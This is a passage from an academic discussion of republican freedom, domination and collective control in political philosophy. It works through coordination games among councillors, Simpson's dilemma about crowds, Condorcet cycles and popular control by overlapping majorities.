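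A third case shows why Ingham and Lovett require common knowledge. Under traditional family law, a husband may forbid his wife to take a job. She may be confident that he never would, but employers are unsure, so they make less effort to recruit her, and she has less reason to learn the skills they want. Even if employers know he wouldn't forbid it, she may not know that they know. Even if she does, a school may not realise this and so may not invite her to enrol. If it were common knowledge that he would never forbid her to work, these doubts would disappear and people would behave differently. The types of husband who would forbid her therefore count, even if she gives them a probability of zero.

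### Nearby possible worlds

The philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini proposed a wider range of possibilities in 2016. Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, explains their proposal using *socially possible worlds*, each a combination of preferences that the members of a society might have. For List and Valentini, a person is free to do something only if nobody stops her in the actual world or in any nearby one. Moen counts a world in which somebody stops her as nearby if that person would probably succeed if he tried.

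In the game, this range depends on whether an intervention would work and hardly at all on the penalty A would face afterwards. One friend could lock the door on the other as easily as the master could call his foreman, because the prison sentence would come only after the door was locked.

Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, object that on this view nobody is ever free to do anything. Their example is Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. She has no wish to, and she would be punished if she did, but neither fact makes the possibility remote in List and Valentini's sense. On this view, then, Mark is no freer to take a nap than a slave whose master happens to allow it. List and Valentini suggest freedom could be a matter of degree, depending on how widely interference is absent across possible worlds. Carter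 and Shnayderman reply that Mark would still score about the same as the slave, since in both cases the other person only has to decide to interfere.

This is a strong objection to using the same range of worlds as a test of control. Under that test, Mark's wife would control every nap he takes, and so would anyone else who could reach the knife. Ingham and Lovett similarly think that List and Valentini's analysis covers every possible type.

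Moen thinks republicans may be able to find a workable position in between, but he finds their threshold very vague. Pettit has said that one can identify the relevant possible worlds only intuitively and with sensitivity to context. Ignorable types at least provide a procedure, which is to imagine an announcement and ask who would behave differently. Deciding which differences are significant still takes judgement.

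Carter and Shnayderman would rather use probabilities. They hold that possible interference reduces a person's freedom in proportion to how likely the interference would be if she tried to act. A slave could then be almost as free as anyone else, but only if the master were extremely unlikely to interfere, to sell the slave, or to die without arranging the slave's release. They regard this as wildly unrealistic, and they are surely right about slavery as it existed.

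But measuring control by probability has the same defect as looking only at actual preferences, because a dictator controls a decision no matter how predictable her wishes are.

### Whether local expectations should matter

Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, argue that Ingham and Lovett also rely on probabilities. The gentle husband is certain not to interfere, but employers are quite likely to reject his wife because of the power he has. If we count the employers among the obstacles she faces, the probability that something will keep her from getting a job is high. So the case doesn't show that she can be unfree when interference is improbable.

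This may be a fair point about the wife's freedom, but it doesn't affect the husband's control. He may want her to have a job, in which case his legal power makes employers reluctant when he wants them to hire her. He controls only whether she may accept an offer, and he would control that even if no employer had ever heard of him.

Their other objection is stronger. They imagine a husband who has the legal power to hold his wife captive at home but no wish to use it. She is terminally ill and so depressed that she doesn't care whether she is at home or outside, and nobody else cares either. If he announced that he would never confine her, nobody would behave differently. The types who would confine her are therefore ignorable, yet he could still keep her at home whenever he liked.

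An announcement may make no difference either because everybody already dismisses the possibility, as with the friends who share a house, or because nobody cares about the choice. In the second case, A is under no constraint. We could repair the definition by asking what people would do if B did want to act. This would suit republicans, because *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) already requires that people be protected whatever they themselves or the powerful might prefer.

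The repair doesn't work for secret powers. Nobody else knows about the device in Jones's brain that gives Black the final say over his vote. If it became common knowledge that Black didn't care how Jones voted, Jones and everyone around him would carry on as before. All types of Black that would interfere are therefore ignorable. We would have to conclude that Black's power is sufficiently constrained, even though nothing constrains it.

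The repair also doesn't help with a master whose kindness is already common knowledge. Announcing it again would change nothing, so his interfering types would be ignorable. Ingham and Lovett could reply that he might change his mind, and that the slave still has reason to keep him in a good mood. That is true of most masters, but we can suppose that everyone is also certain his mood will last. He could still stop her by taking a short walk, and republicans would want to say that he dominates her.

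So the solution makes the verdict depend on what people in a particular place expect. Ingham and Lovett accept this, saying that which types are ignorable will vary somewhat with culture and history. Whether this is a fault depends on what the expectations are about.

Some expectations affect what A can do. If the council expects mayors to bully officials and has stopped objecting, the mayor's threat costs her less, so she has more real control over Joel. Expectations about what A wants can sometimes affect what A can do as well. Suppose a false rumour spreads that one of the friends would gladly go to prison to keep the other indoors. If he hears the rumour, he can make an empty threat that the other friend will believe. This costs him far less than kidnapping, so the rumour gives him some real control. If he never hears it, the other friend may still act cautiously around him for years,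 but he gains nothing he can use. Announcing the truth would change the frightened friend's behaviour in both cases, so the definition treats them alike.

Lovett and Pettit are more careful with a similar criterion, Pettit's *eyeball test*. People pass it if, by the most demanding local standards, they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Lovett and Pettit say the test can show only whether somebody has enough protection against a power we already know another agent has. They compare it to checking whether a child has recovered from measles. The disappearance of the spots is a good sign only if the child had measles. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* likewise treats failing the eyeball test as a possible symptom of domination, not as domination itself.

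For questions about control, we can often avoid the problem by stating what an agent would have to do or accept in order to intervene. The master can keep his slave at home by taking a short walk. The mayor can block the permit if she is willing to annoy the council. One friend can keep the other indoors if he is willing to spend years in prison. These statements are true whatever the agents want and whatever their neighbours think of them. They let us distinguish the master from the friend without deciding which types are too strange to consider. This is close to Harsanyi's recommendation, since we report what using a power would require as well as its effect.

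Knowing how heavy a burden intervening would impose isn't always enough to settle whether someone has control. A court may need a yes or no answer, and the same punishment deters some people much more than others. To judge whether a burden is heavy enough to remove someone's control in practice, we need some idea of the people who might have to bear it. Ignorable types are one way to take those people into account, but they suit the republicans' question of whether people must live warily around each other better than the question of who can settle a decision.

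## Groups whose members must act together

A master who can keep his slave at home by taking a short walk will do so if he cares enough. The same reasoning often fails for groups. If Ann and Ben both want a library, but anyone who votes for a failed proposal loses their job, they could both vote against it because each expects the other to. So we can't tell whether a group controls an outcome just from how much its members want it and what each would have to give up for it.

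### Simpson's dilemma

Republicans rely on citizens to check the state's enormous power over them. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that any power that lets citizens do this also lets them dominate one another. He starts from three claims that he finds in Pettit's work:

- One agent's power over another is harmless only if something outside the powerful agent's own will controls it. Kindness and moral principle don't count.
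- The state has such power over everyone, and in the last resort only the citizens can control it, by being ready to vote, protest and even rebel.
- The citizens are not a group agent, so they can hold this power only as individuals who could act together.

Simpson argues that nobody can be free in the republican sense, whether or not people have a power merely because they could act together. If they do, any set of strangers has power over anyone they could jointly overpower, and only their consciences hold them back. If they don't, the citizens have no power over the state, and the state dominates them. The dilemma also applies to control in general, where we seem forced to say either that every crowd controls what passers-by do or that electorates control nothing.

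Simpson supports his view of crowds with an example in which a slave has three masters, any two of whom are strong enough to interfere with him. In one version, one master is ready to attack and the other two are too kind to join in. Each of these two clearly has power over the slave, since he would suffer if either changed her mind. In another version, all three are kind. Two of them would now have to change their minds to harm him, but he would still be wise to keep his masters happy. Simpson infers that the three dominate him together.

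Simpson takes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny a test that changes what one master wants and holds everyone else's will fixed. We can't detect this power that way. But the test also misses powers that groups plainly have. For example, holidaymakers on a beach can form a chain to rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. Simpson therefore adds a test for groups. We imagine that every member wills to interfere by coordinating with the others, hold everything else fixed, and ask whether they succeed. The three kind masters pass this test, and so would the customers in almost any café.

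### Two councillors

Ingham and Lovett answer Simpson with a version of their game that has two interveners. Suppose the town has taken away the mayor's power over planning officers. Instead, two councillors, Kim and Leo, can block Joel's permit for the library, but only if both file objections. Each decides without knowing what the other has done. Blocking the library is worth v = 5 to each of them, and a councillor who files an objection loses c = 2 in goodwill. The table gives Kim's payoff first and Leo's second.

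| | Leo objects | Leo stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Kim objects | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| Kim stays silent | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Kim expects Leo to object, she gets 3 by objecting and 0 by staying silent, so she objects. If she expects him to stay silent, objecting gets her −2, so she stays silent too. Leo reasons in the same way. If they don't randomise, the game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both object and one in which neither does. It isn't an equilibrium for only one of them to object, because that person would do better by staying silent.

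If Kim isn't sure what Leo will do, and thinks he will object with probability p, she can expect 5p − 2 from objecting. This is more than 0 only if p is greater than 0.4. In general, objecting is worthwhile if the probability that the other will object is greater than c/v. (In a third equilibrium, each objects with probability exactly 0.4, but the slightest change in either's expectations would upset it.)

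Suppose that blocking the library is worth 500 to each of them. If both object, each gains 498. But a lone objector still gets −2, so if each is certain that the other will stay silent, neither has reason to object. Mutual silence therefore remains an equilibrium however large v becomes. Kim and Leo pass the forcing test, because their two objections block the permit whatever Joel does. But in the silent equilibrium they fail the equilibrium test, because they would not act however much they cared about the outcome.

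Ingham and Lovett build this difference into their definition by adapting their two conditions for a single agent. A group has the ability to frustrate B's choice if it meets these conditions:

- If the members' actions add up to a joint intervention, B will not do the act, even if B would otherwise prefer to.
- If every member prefers that B not do the act and cares enough, they will all choose actions that add up to a joint intervention.

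The members need not all do the same thing. Ingham and Lovett call a group that meets both conditions a *team*. They call a group a *mere multitude* if it fails the second condition because of a collective action problem.

A group that passes this test won't necessarily act whenever acting would be worthwhile, because the game has infinitely many equilibria once we allow v to vary. For example, Kim and Leo might both object only when blocking the library is worth at least 4 to each of them, twice what an objection costs. They would then be a team, but if blocking the library were worth 3 to each, they would let the permit through, although each would have gained 1 if both had objected.

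Simpson's test gives a different result for the silent councillors because he assumes that people who coordinate use *team reasoning*, meaning that each asks what the group should do and then does her part. If Kim and Leo reasoned like this, they would both object, since that is best for the pair. But if we suppose that each wills to interfere by coordinating, we have already assumed a solution to their problem. Ingham and Lovett suppose only that the members want the result, and then ask whether they would coordinate. This seems the better test of control, because we also test individuals by changing what they want without giving them any new means of getting it.

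### What the members know about each other

So far, Kim and Leo have each known how much the library matters to the other. Ingham and Lovett also work out what happens when each knows only her or his own value. If we multiply the numbers in their example by eight, each councillor's v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, and an objection still costs 2. Suppose Leo objects if his v is at least 4. He then objects with probability 1/2, so Kim should object if half her v is at least 2, that is, if her v is also at least 4. Both using this cutoff is an equilibrium. A councillor whose v is 3 stays silent, although she would object if she were sure that doing so would block the permit.

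With these numbers, a small increase in the cost of objecting would end the pair's control, because neither can be sure what the other wants. If an objection cost 2.1 and Leo kept his cutoff of 4, Kim's cutoff would be 4.2. Leo, seeing that Kim was now less likely to object, would raise his own cutoff to about 4.4, Kim would raise hers again, and so on until neither of them ever objected. The permit would then go through even if both values were 8.

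Beliefs also matter in Simpson's example from rural India. A Dalit, a member of a group that higher castes have traditionally treated as untouchable, takes water from a well that those castes also use. He could fend off one attacker but not several. The villagers have all come to reject caste, so nobody bothers him. Simpson says they still dominate him, because only their moral convictions protect him.

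Ingham and Lovett reply that this depends on what the villagers believe about each other. Suppose everyone believes that everyone else rejects caste. Even if every villager privately changed his mind, each would expect to be alone and would leave the Dalit in peace. Now suppose it is common knowledge that people in the area support caste rules and join in enforcing them. The villagers at the well would then act together if they wanted to, so they have power over the Dalit even if those present happen to reject caste. (Jafarov and Huseynli explain the first verdict by saying that the villagers' hostile types are ignorable. Ingham and Lovett's reason is more basic: these villagers have no joint ability that would need constraining.)

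This reply works only if we change what the villagers want without changing what they believe about each other. That is reasonable if we are asking what they could do this afternoon. Over several years, villagers who had changed their minds would probably find each other, so the beliefs that protect the Dalit might not last. Ingham and Lovett also consider a cascade, in which one villager attacks with little hope of support and a second joins him, which encourages a third. If wanting to stop the Dalit would set off such a cascade, the villagers are able to do so after all.

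Lovett and Pettit give Simpson a similar answer. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could attack her together. Two neighbours who both want to attack her must also know that they share this wish and have an obvious plan, such as where and when to meet. Finding out whether a neighbour shares the wish is risky, since most people would react badly to being asked to help mug somebody. Lovett and Pettit therefore distinguish a *capable team* from people who might merely become one. If the members of a capable team came to share a wish, they would know that they shared it and how to act on it. Lovett and Pettit accept that the citizens' power to resist the state belongs to a potential team, but deny that every potential team has a comparable power.

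### When only some members need to act

Kim and Leo can't leave the work to each other, because the plan fails unless both object. In most groups, though, some members can choose not to take part without affecting the result. In 1984, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed a game in which a group of n people succeeds if at least k of them contribute. Ingham and Lovett's game is a special case of it.

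Suppose there are five councillors and any three objections block the permit, with the same values and costs as before. If exactly three object, each of them gets 3 and would get 0 by withdrawing, since the permit would then go through. The other two already get 5 and would gain nothing by objecting. Each of the ten possible trios therefore gives an equilibrium. Four or five objections can't be an equilibrium, because any objector could save 2 by withdrawing. Having no objections is still an equilibrium, because one objection alone would not block the permit.

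The five therefore need to be confident that enough of them will object, and they need to settle who will. Each would rather be one of the two who *free ride*, meaning that they enjoy the result without contributing to it.

A councillor should now object only if the probability that her objection will be decisive, meaning that exactly two of the other four object, is at least 0.4. Suppose that the councillors have no way to divide up the work, and that each of the other four is equally likely to object, independently of the rest. The probability that exactly two of them object is highest when each does so with probability 1/2, which makes it 6/16, or 0.375. So no councillor in this position has a good enough reason to object, however likely she thinks the others are to do so. If blocking the library were worth 6 instead of 5, a probability of 1/3 would be enough, and objecting could make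 sense.

Requiring everyone to act removes free riding but makes the group more dependent on its least reliable member. If all ten councillors had to object, and each of the other nine were 90% likely to do so, the probability that all nine would object would be only about 0.39. A councillor with v = 5 would then stay silent, even with only this small doubt about each colleague.

Ingham and Lovett conclude that for a random collection of strangers, who don't know each other's preferences and may each hope to free ride, the most realistic equilibrium is the one in which nobody acts. This is plausible as a claim about what usually happens, but strangers can still act together if they care a great deal and it is obvious who should do what, as when three people happen to be standing next to a fallen tree and an injured jogger.

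### Firms, owners and citizens

A monopolist that wanted to stop somebody from buying its product could refuse to sell to her or charge more than she could pay. In a perfectly competitive market, the firms could jointly do the same by producing less, which would raise the price. But one firm's output has almost no effect on the price, and no firm expects the rest to follow if it cuts production. The firms therefore fail the second condition, even if they all want to stop her from buying. According to Ingham and Lovett, laws against price fixing keep the firms from solving this coordination problem, though it remains physically possible for all of them to produce less.

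Two people who own a business together are more likely to be a team. Suppose that, if both sign it, they can adopt a rule that any employee who criticises the firm in public will lose her job. If they talk every day and each expects the other to sign whatever they both want, they control whether employees speak out, at least if the employees can't easily find other jobs. If the owners have fallen out so badly that each assumes the other would refuse to sign anything, they keep the same legal rights but fail the second condition, so they lack control until they trust each other again.

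Consumers can overcome the same problem if an organisation calls a boycott. Ingham and Lovett point out that such organisation can serve bad purposes too, as in boycotts of shops that voluntarily desegregated during the civil rights era.

Suppose an official wants to have a journalist arrested, and the citizens can stop him by protesting or by voting him out. The first condition holds if the official cares enough about keeping his job. The second requires that enough citizens would take part if they cared about the rule of law. According to Ingham and Lovett, whether they would depends on the country's institutions and political culture. People under the old European monarchies could have rebelled together, but they normally had no means of coordinating, so successful revolutions were rare.

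Citizens also face the free-rider problem, and Ingham and Lovett rely partly on a sense of civic duty to overcome it. Suppose a protest needs 60 of 100 citizens, and taking part lowers each participant's payoff by 2. A citizen who expects 80 others to come can't affect the result, so she would ordinarily stay at home. But she goes if guilt about letting the others down would lower her payoff by 3. If everyone feels this way, all 100 taking part is an equilibrium. If nobody expects a protest, however, staying at home lets nobody down, so inaction is an equilibrium too. Citizens with a sense of duty therefore still need shared expectations to act together.

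Lynch mobs can have a sense of duty as well. If we allow citizens this motive when we test their control over officials, we have to allow it to a mob when we test its control over a victim. Lovett and Pettit believe that the norms and civic organisations that help people resist an abusive government also make it harder to attack individuals, because anyone who tried to organise an attack would be condemned. This is true only of some societies. In their own example, a Black man enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that the rest would support anyone who told him to leave, so they have power over him even if nobody speaks.

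Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue. Ingham and Lovett reject his argument, but their own view also requires virtuous citizens, since institutions can't protect anyone from officials if nobody is willing to use them.

### Which equilibrium the group is in

On this account, whether the same people under the same rules control a decision can depend on what they expect of each other. One could object that Kim and Leo are able to block the permit but just don't, and that the account therefore confuses being unwilling with being unable, a mistake Braham and Holler warned against.

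Yet Kim and Leo would each object if they expected the other to. If either stays silent, the other cannot block the permit, but nothing outside the pair prevents them from blocking it together. So they are jointly able to block it in the sense that matters for comparing rules, but whether they control it now also depends on what they expect of each other.

This is less worrying because the choice of equilibrium is often not arbitrary. Members who care a lot will stay silent only if they are very sure that the others will too. With v = 5, Kim stays silent only if she thinks it at least 60% likely that Leo will. With v = 500, she would have to be at least 99.6% sure. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that players with nothing else to guide them will choose the action that would be best if the other player were equally likely to choose either action. By this standard,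 known as *risk dominance*, Kim and Leo both object if v is greater than 4 and stay silent if it is less.

They can also talk. If Kim tells Leo that she will object, he has good reason to believe her, because she would get 0 if he objected alone and so would gain nothing by misleading him. Talking is less effective when only three of five councillors need to object. All five may agree that three of them should do it, but each may then say that she is too busy to be one of the three. A chair who names three people would help more than a long discussion.

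Some solution concepts assume that groups can always coordinate. In a *strong Nash equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group of players can all do better by changing their actions together while everyone else's actions stay the same. Staying silent is not a strong equilibrium, because Kim and Leo would each gain 3 by objecting together. If both object, neither can do better by switching alone or with the other, so that equilibrium is strong.

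If the test of control used strong Nash equilibrium, Kim and Leo would never fail it when v is greater than c, and neither would two strangers in a park. We would have ruled out coordination failure by assumption, and Simpson's argument about crowds would apply again. Many games also have no strong equilibrium. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two suspects are each better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither confesses than if both do. Both confessing is the only ordinary equilibrium, and it isn't strong, because the suspects would gain by staying silent together.

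A weaker concept, *coalition-proof equilibrium*, counts only joint changes that the members would have no reason to abandon afterwards. The suspects' agreement to stay silent doesn't count, since each would break it. Kim and Leo would have no reason to break their agreement to object, so their silence isn't coalition-proof either. Both concepts suit councillors who can speak freely in private, but not people who can't find out who shares their wishes.

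How easily people can talk also matters for Simpson's three masters. Lovett and Pettit allow that the masters might find it very easy to become a capable team, and that in that case the slave might have good reason to fear them, but say that the masters don't dominate him until they actually have the shared awareness and the plan. This is hard to accept if the masters are sitting in the same room and could settle the matter in one sentence.

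We can avoid that result by including the conversation in the game. If each master would speak up as soon as she cared enough, and the others would respond, the three meet both of Ingham and Lovett's conditions even before any of them speaks. Neighbours who would have to ask one another about attacking a jogger usually don't meet the conditions, because asking is dangerous and they would expect a refusal. The result then depends on how hard it would be to organise in the time available, which also determines whether the holidaymakers can save the swimmer.

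### When doing nothing is enough

Kolodny revived Simpson's charge in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. He argues that if the people can check the state, they can also harm an individual by lifting the check, since the state will then harm that person for them.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies by distinguishing two kinds of group. A local council can make new plans for whatever situation arises. The lifeguards it hires have ready plans for a few situations, such as a swimmer with cramp or one caught in a current. Pettit thinks the people are like the lifeguards, because the constitution gives them ways to choose representatives and challenge officials, but no plan for picking on an individual. Similarly, following the rules of the road lets drivers jointly avoid collisions but doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together. Pettit adds that people who can jointly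 check the state may have no joint plan to stop checking it, just as drivers may have no plan for abandoning the rules of the road.

The comparison with drivers holds for attacks that need organising, but it is doubtful for Kolodny's case. Drivers need each other's cooperation to change the rules of the road, because a driver who abandons them alone will probably crash. But a citizen can stay at home during a protest without anyone's cooperation. Suppose an official would like to put Dora in jail and only the prospect of a protest stops him. If the citizens all came to want Dora in jail, each would stay at home whatever she expected the others to do, because protesting would lower her payoff by 2 and might produce a result she doesn't want.

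If we count staying at home as a way of intervening, these citizens meet both of Ingham and Lovett's conditions without communicating or trusting one another. Their control is limited, since an official with no wish to jail Dora would do so only if they organised to make him. Courts and newspapers may also protect her whether or not the public cares. But members of an unpopular minority often face officials who are already hostile, so the majority's difficulty in organising an attack may do little to protect them.

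Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, describes a similar case. In a society without taxis, every driver refuses lifts to Black hitchhikers out of prejudice, while many give lifts to white ones. Kolodny doubts that refusing someone a lift interferes with her choice, and he finds it hard to make sense of domination where nobody can say who or what dominates. He would say instead that white people have more power than Black people.

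The drivers together determine whether a Black hitchhiker gets a lift, and they can keep her at the roadside without a leader or a plan. Their control over getting her a lift is weaker, because even if they all came to want her to reach her destination, one of them would have to stop, and each might leave that to the next driver.

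## Several groups controlling the same decision

An electorate contains many groups large enough to win a vote. On the three-member library committee, each of the three pairs could outvote the remaining member, and a hundred voters form more majorities than anyone could list. These majorities often want different things, so it is unclear how they could all control the same decision.

### Every option has a majority against it

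In Ingham's war example, a government can escalate a war, end it or carry on as before. Suppose the country has 100 citizens with these rankings:

| Group | Citizens | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 40 | Escalate | End | Carry on |
| Doves | 35 | End | Carry on | Escalate |
| Centrists | 25 | Carry on | Escalate | End |

If the government escalates, the 60 doves and centrists would rather it carried on. If it carries on, 75 people would rather it ended the war. If it ends the war, 65 people would rather it escalated.

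A *Condorcet winner* is an option that no majority would swap for another, and the *core* is the set of all such options. In this example the core is empty, which social choice theorists call Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

Requiring more than a bare majority doesn't always help. Suppose the five-member committee has to choose between sites A, B, C, D and E. Ann ranks them in alphabetical order. The others follow the same order from a different starting point, returning to A after E. Ben starts at B, Cleo at C, Hana at D and Ivo at E. Four of the five then prefer A to B, and four also prefer B to C, C to D, D to E and E to A. Whichever site the committee chooses, there is another that four members prefer.

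Whether such cases are common depends largely on how many dimensions the options have. When the committee was choosing only how much to spend on books, the middle member's ideal was a Condorcet winner. Suppose it also decides how much to spend on music, and each member prefers combinations closer to their own ideal on a graph of the two amounts. Ann wants to spend nothing on either, Ben half a million on each, and Cleo a million on each. Ben's ideal is still a Condorcet winner, because it lies on the straight line between the other two ideals, so any change would be worse for Ben and at least one other member.

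But if Ben's ideal for music rises to 510,000, his ideal is no longer on the line, and Ann and Cleo would both rather spend 505,000 on each. Ben and Ann would both prefer some other combination to that one, and whatever the combination, some pair would want to replace it. Ingham explains that this is typical. When options vary in two or more dimensions and people favour compromises between options they like, the smallest change in their preferences can remove a Condorcet winner. With more dimensions, people have more ways to trade, since each can concede what matters less to her.

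The political theorist Gerry Mackie argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare in practice. He relied partly on experiments in which groups voting by majority rule settled on stable decisions. Ingham replies that "cycle" can mean either that a group keeps changing its decision and returns to where it started, or only that majorities prefer b to a, c to b and a to c. The experimenters had set up cycles of preferences to see how people would behave, so a stable decision doesn't show that there was no cycle of preferences. The government in the war example could escalate for ten years without changing course, even though a majority would still prefer something else.

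Others hope that discussion will remove cycles by helping people agree on what they disagree about. For this to work, people would have to agree that only one dimension matters, not just that there are two. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that deliberation did bring people's preferences closer to a single dimension, but those preferences already had a Condorcet winner before deliberation. Ingham argues that the remedy needs to be tested on groups that have cycles to begin with. He acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence either way about how often cycles occur.

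### Riker's argument

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought a key feature of democracy is that the government keeps responding to citizens' preferences. By this standard, Spain's government seems to have failed when it supported the invasion of Iraq, which a large majority of Spaniards opposed. But if responding to citizens means never choosing an option when a majority prefers another, the government in the war example has nothing left to choose.

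Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that it is meaningless to demand that policy follow the will of the people. He thought elections could only let voters remove officials, which he called "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". He also opposed giving citizens a more direct part in government through referendums or citizens' juries.

A government could follow a fixed rule for responding to preferences, but Ingham points out that any rule that covers cycles has at least one of three defects. It treats citizens unequally, sometimes chooses an option that everyone thinks is worse than another, or sometimes switches from x to y after x becomes more popular relative to y.

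For example, suppose the government chooses the option that the most people rank first, and escalates if there is a tie. At first it escalates, because 40 people rank escalating first. Then one dove becomes a centrist, and after that so do seven of the all-or-nothing group. Now 33 people rank escalating first, 34 rank ending the war first and 33 rank carrying on first, so the government ends the war. Yet 66 people now prefer escalating to ending the war, one more than before. If the government had ignored the last person's change of mind, it would have continued to escalate, which is now his second choice, rather than end the war, which is his last.

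Ingham thinks Riker's argument implies nearly the opposite of what Riker concluded. He compares citizens to people in a taxi. The driver controls where the taxi goes because he steers it, even if his preferences are so muddled that he drives in circles. A passenger controls the destination only if the driver would take him wherever he wanted to go. Citizens in a popular assembly are like the driver, since they make the laws themselves even if their collective preferences cycle. Citizens who only elect officials are like the passenger. Their control depends on officials doing what they want, so representative government becomes hard to defend if "what they want" has no meaning.

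This is a good reply to Riker, but it doesn't explain how voters could control the officials they elect.

### Control by many majorities

Ingham's later work explains popular control without relying on a single will of the people. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (Ingham 2016) gives a precise sense in which majorities can have control even when the core is empty. *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (Ingham 2019) develops this idea into a theory of democracy in which many overlapping majorities can have control at the same time.

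His definition of popular control in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (Ingham 2016) is a useful starting point. The people control policy in some area if, for any particular policy in that area, the government would enact it if it were their collective will. To avoid the words "collective will", we can ask the same question about each majority, and add the requirement from Ingham and Lovett's work that its members care enough. A majority M then controls a decision if it meets this condition:

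- For every option x, if all the members of M preferred x to every other option and cared enough about getting it, the result would be x.

Every majority can meet this condition at the same time. Any two majorities share at least one member, because together they have more members than the whole electorate. A shared member has only one favourite, so one majority cannot call for x while the other calls for y. Two groups with no members in common could not both have this kind of control, because one might want x and the other y.

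The government that picks the option with the most first choices gives every majority control, because an option that more than half the citizens like best always wins. Majorities can therefore control a decision even under a rule that sometimes responds perversely, though this rule does so only when no majority agrees on a favourite.

The condition is weaker than requiring that a majority get its way whenever all its members prefer x to y. In the war example, that stronger requirement would rule out all three options if everyone cared enough. A group can therefore control a decision in the weaker sense even if the government chooses something that all the group's members think is worse than another option.

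This theory largely agrees with the forcing test about an assembly that votes by majority rule, since any majority can pass what it likes if its members can coordinate. The two differ about elected governments such as class rule, under which any majority can remove any official but no majority controls policy.

### A mayor who divides the money

Dividing a fixed sum is an especially difficult case for popular control. Suppose a mayor has 6 million to divide among three equal districts, North, East and South. If each district wants as much as possible for itself, the core is empty, because under any division at least one district gets something, and the other two would both gain by splitting its share. If each district gets 2 million, North and East would prefer to get 3 million each and leave South nothing. East and South would then prefer a division that gives East 4 million and South 2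 million.

Ingham uses a game to show that majorities can control an incumbent even when all the incumbent does is redistribute. We can see how by giving the three districts opinions about the whole division, which may be selfish or fair. Each district votes as a block. The mayor cares only about being re-elected, for which he needs two districts, and he knows what each district wants. Each district likes him for other reasons, by an amount worth 1, but resents him by an amount v if it doesn't get the division it likes best. The more a district cares about the division, the larger its v. A district therefore votes against him if it doesn't get the division it likes best and its v is more than 1.

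The table shows what the mayor does if v is 2 for every district. Each division lists the millions for North, East and South in that order.

| North's favourite | East's favourite | South's favourite | Mayor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 0 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 3, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 3 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 6 | Any division |

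In the first row, the mayor would lose the votes of North and East, and therefore the election, if he chose anything except 3, 3, 0. The same reasoning applies to any pair that agrees, so all three pairs control the division. In the last row, each district wants everything for itself. The mayor can please at most one of them, so he will lose whatever he does, and the election gives him no reason to prefer one division to another. The pairs still have control in that row, because any two districts that came to agree would get their way, but while they all disagree, the mayor decides.

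Suppose East's v in the first row is only 0.5. East will vote for the mayor anyway, so the mayor needs only one of the others. He can please North with 3, 3, 0 or South with 2, 2, 2, and the pair of North and East no longer gets its way. This doesn't mean that the pair lacks control, because it would get its way if East cared more.

The game leaves out two difficulties. Voters who feel no resentment may have little reason to punish a decision that the mayor has already made. And a majority in a real district has thousands of members, who may fail to coordinate, as Kim and Leo did.

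### Indifferent voters

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that the people do not really rule in a democracy. He thought the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge, and so has no definite opinion about most policies. He reasoned that the people's will cannot determine anything if they don't have one.

Ingham answers with the example of an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank. The banker is afraid of losing his job, so he would adopt any monetary policy the autocrat wanted. The autocrat finds the subject boring and has no opinion. He still controls monetary policy, just as a rider who lets her horse wander controls where it goes if it would turn whenever she wanted. It would be odd to say that the autocrat gains control of the bank when he forms an opinion.

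An autocrat in a coma controls nothing, even if everyone would obey him if he woke up. A mountain does not control its surroundings either, even if they would obey it if it had wishes. Ingham therefore requires that an agent actually be capable of having a will. It is doubtful whether a whole people can have one, and Ingham sets that problem aside in his article on Schumpeter. The requirement is easier to meet if we test one majority at a time, because we only need to suppose that the majority's members, who are ordinary people, all come to want the same thing.

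The definition also leaves out what citizens intend. Districts that vote against the mayor out of resentment may not be trying to direct him, but the division of the money still follows their wishes. Ingham allows for other mechanisms too, such as voters choosing candidates who already share their views. Ignoring intentions seems right if we want to know whose preferences settle a decision, but intentions probably matter more if we want to praise or blame voters for it.

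Control can be more or less secure. North and East get the division they agree on however strongly South objects. Cleo's control when she has the casting vote is less secure, because she would lose it if Ann and Ben stopped disagreeing. If the mayor isn't afraid of losing and follows majorities only because he thinks it his duty, the majorities still meet the condition and have control today, but they would lose it if he changed his principles. Republicans would say that citizens who depend on a mayor's conscience are still at his mercy. That is a reason to want more secure control, but it doesn't show that the mayor's present decisions fail to follow what majorities want.

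### Controlling a decision through somebody else

Several agents can also control the same decision in a chain, like the newspaper owner and his readers. In another of Ingham's examples, an adviser can persuade the autocrat to want any policy. Ingham argues that the autocrat still controls the decision. The adviser has a reason to manipulate him rather than somebody else because the autocrat's wishes determine the policy.

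But manipulation may take away the autocrat's control over things he cares about more. Ingham compares him with an investor who knows nothing about finance and has a dishonest adviser. The investor's instructions decide what he buys, so he controls what is in his portfolio, but not when he can afford to retire. Similarly, voters whom politicians have misled about economics may control taxes but not unemployment.

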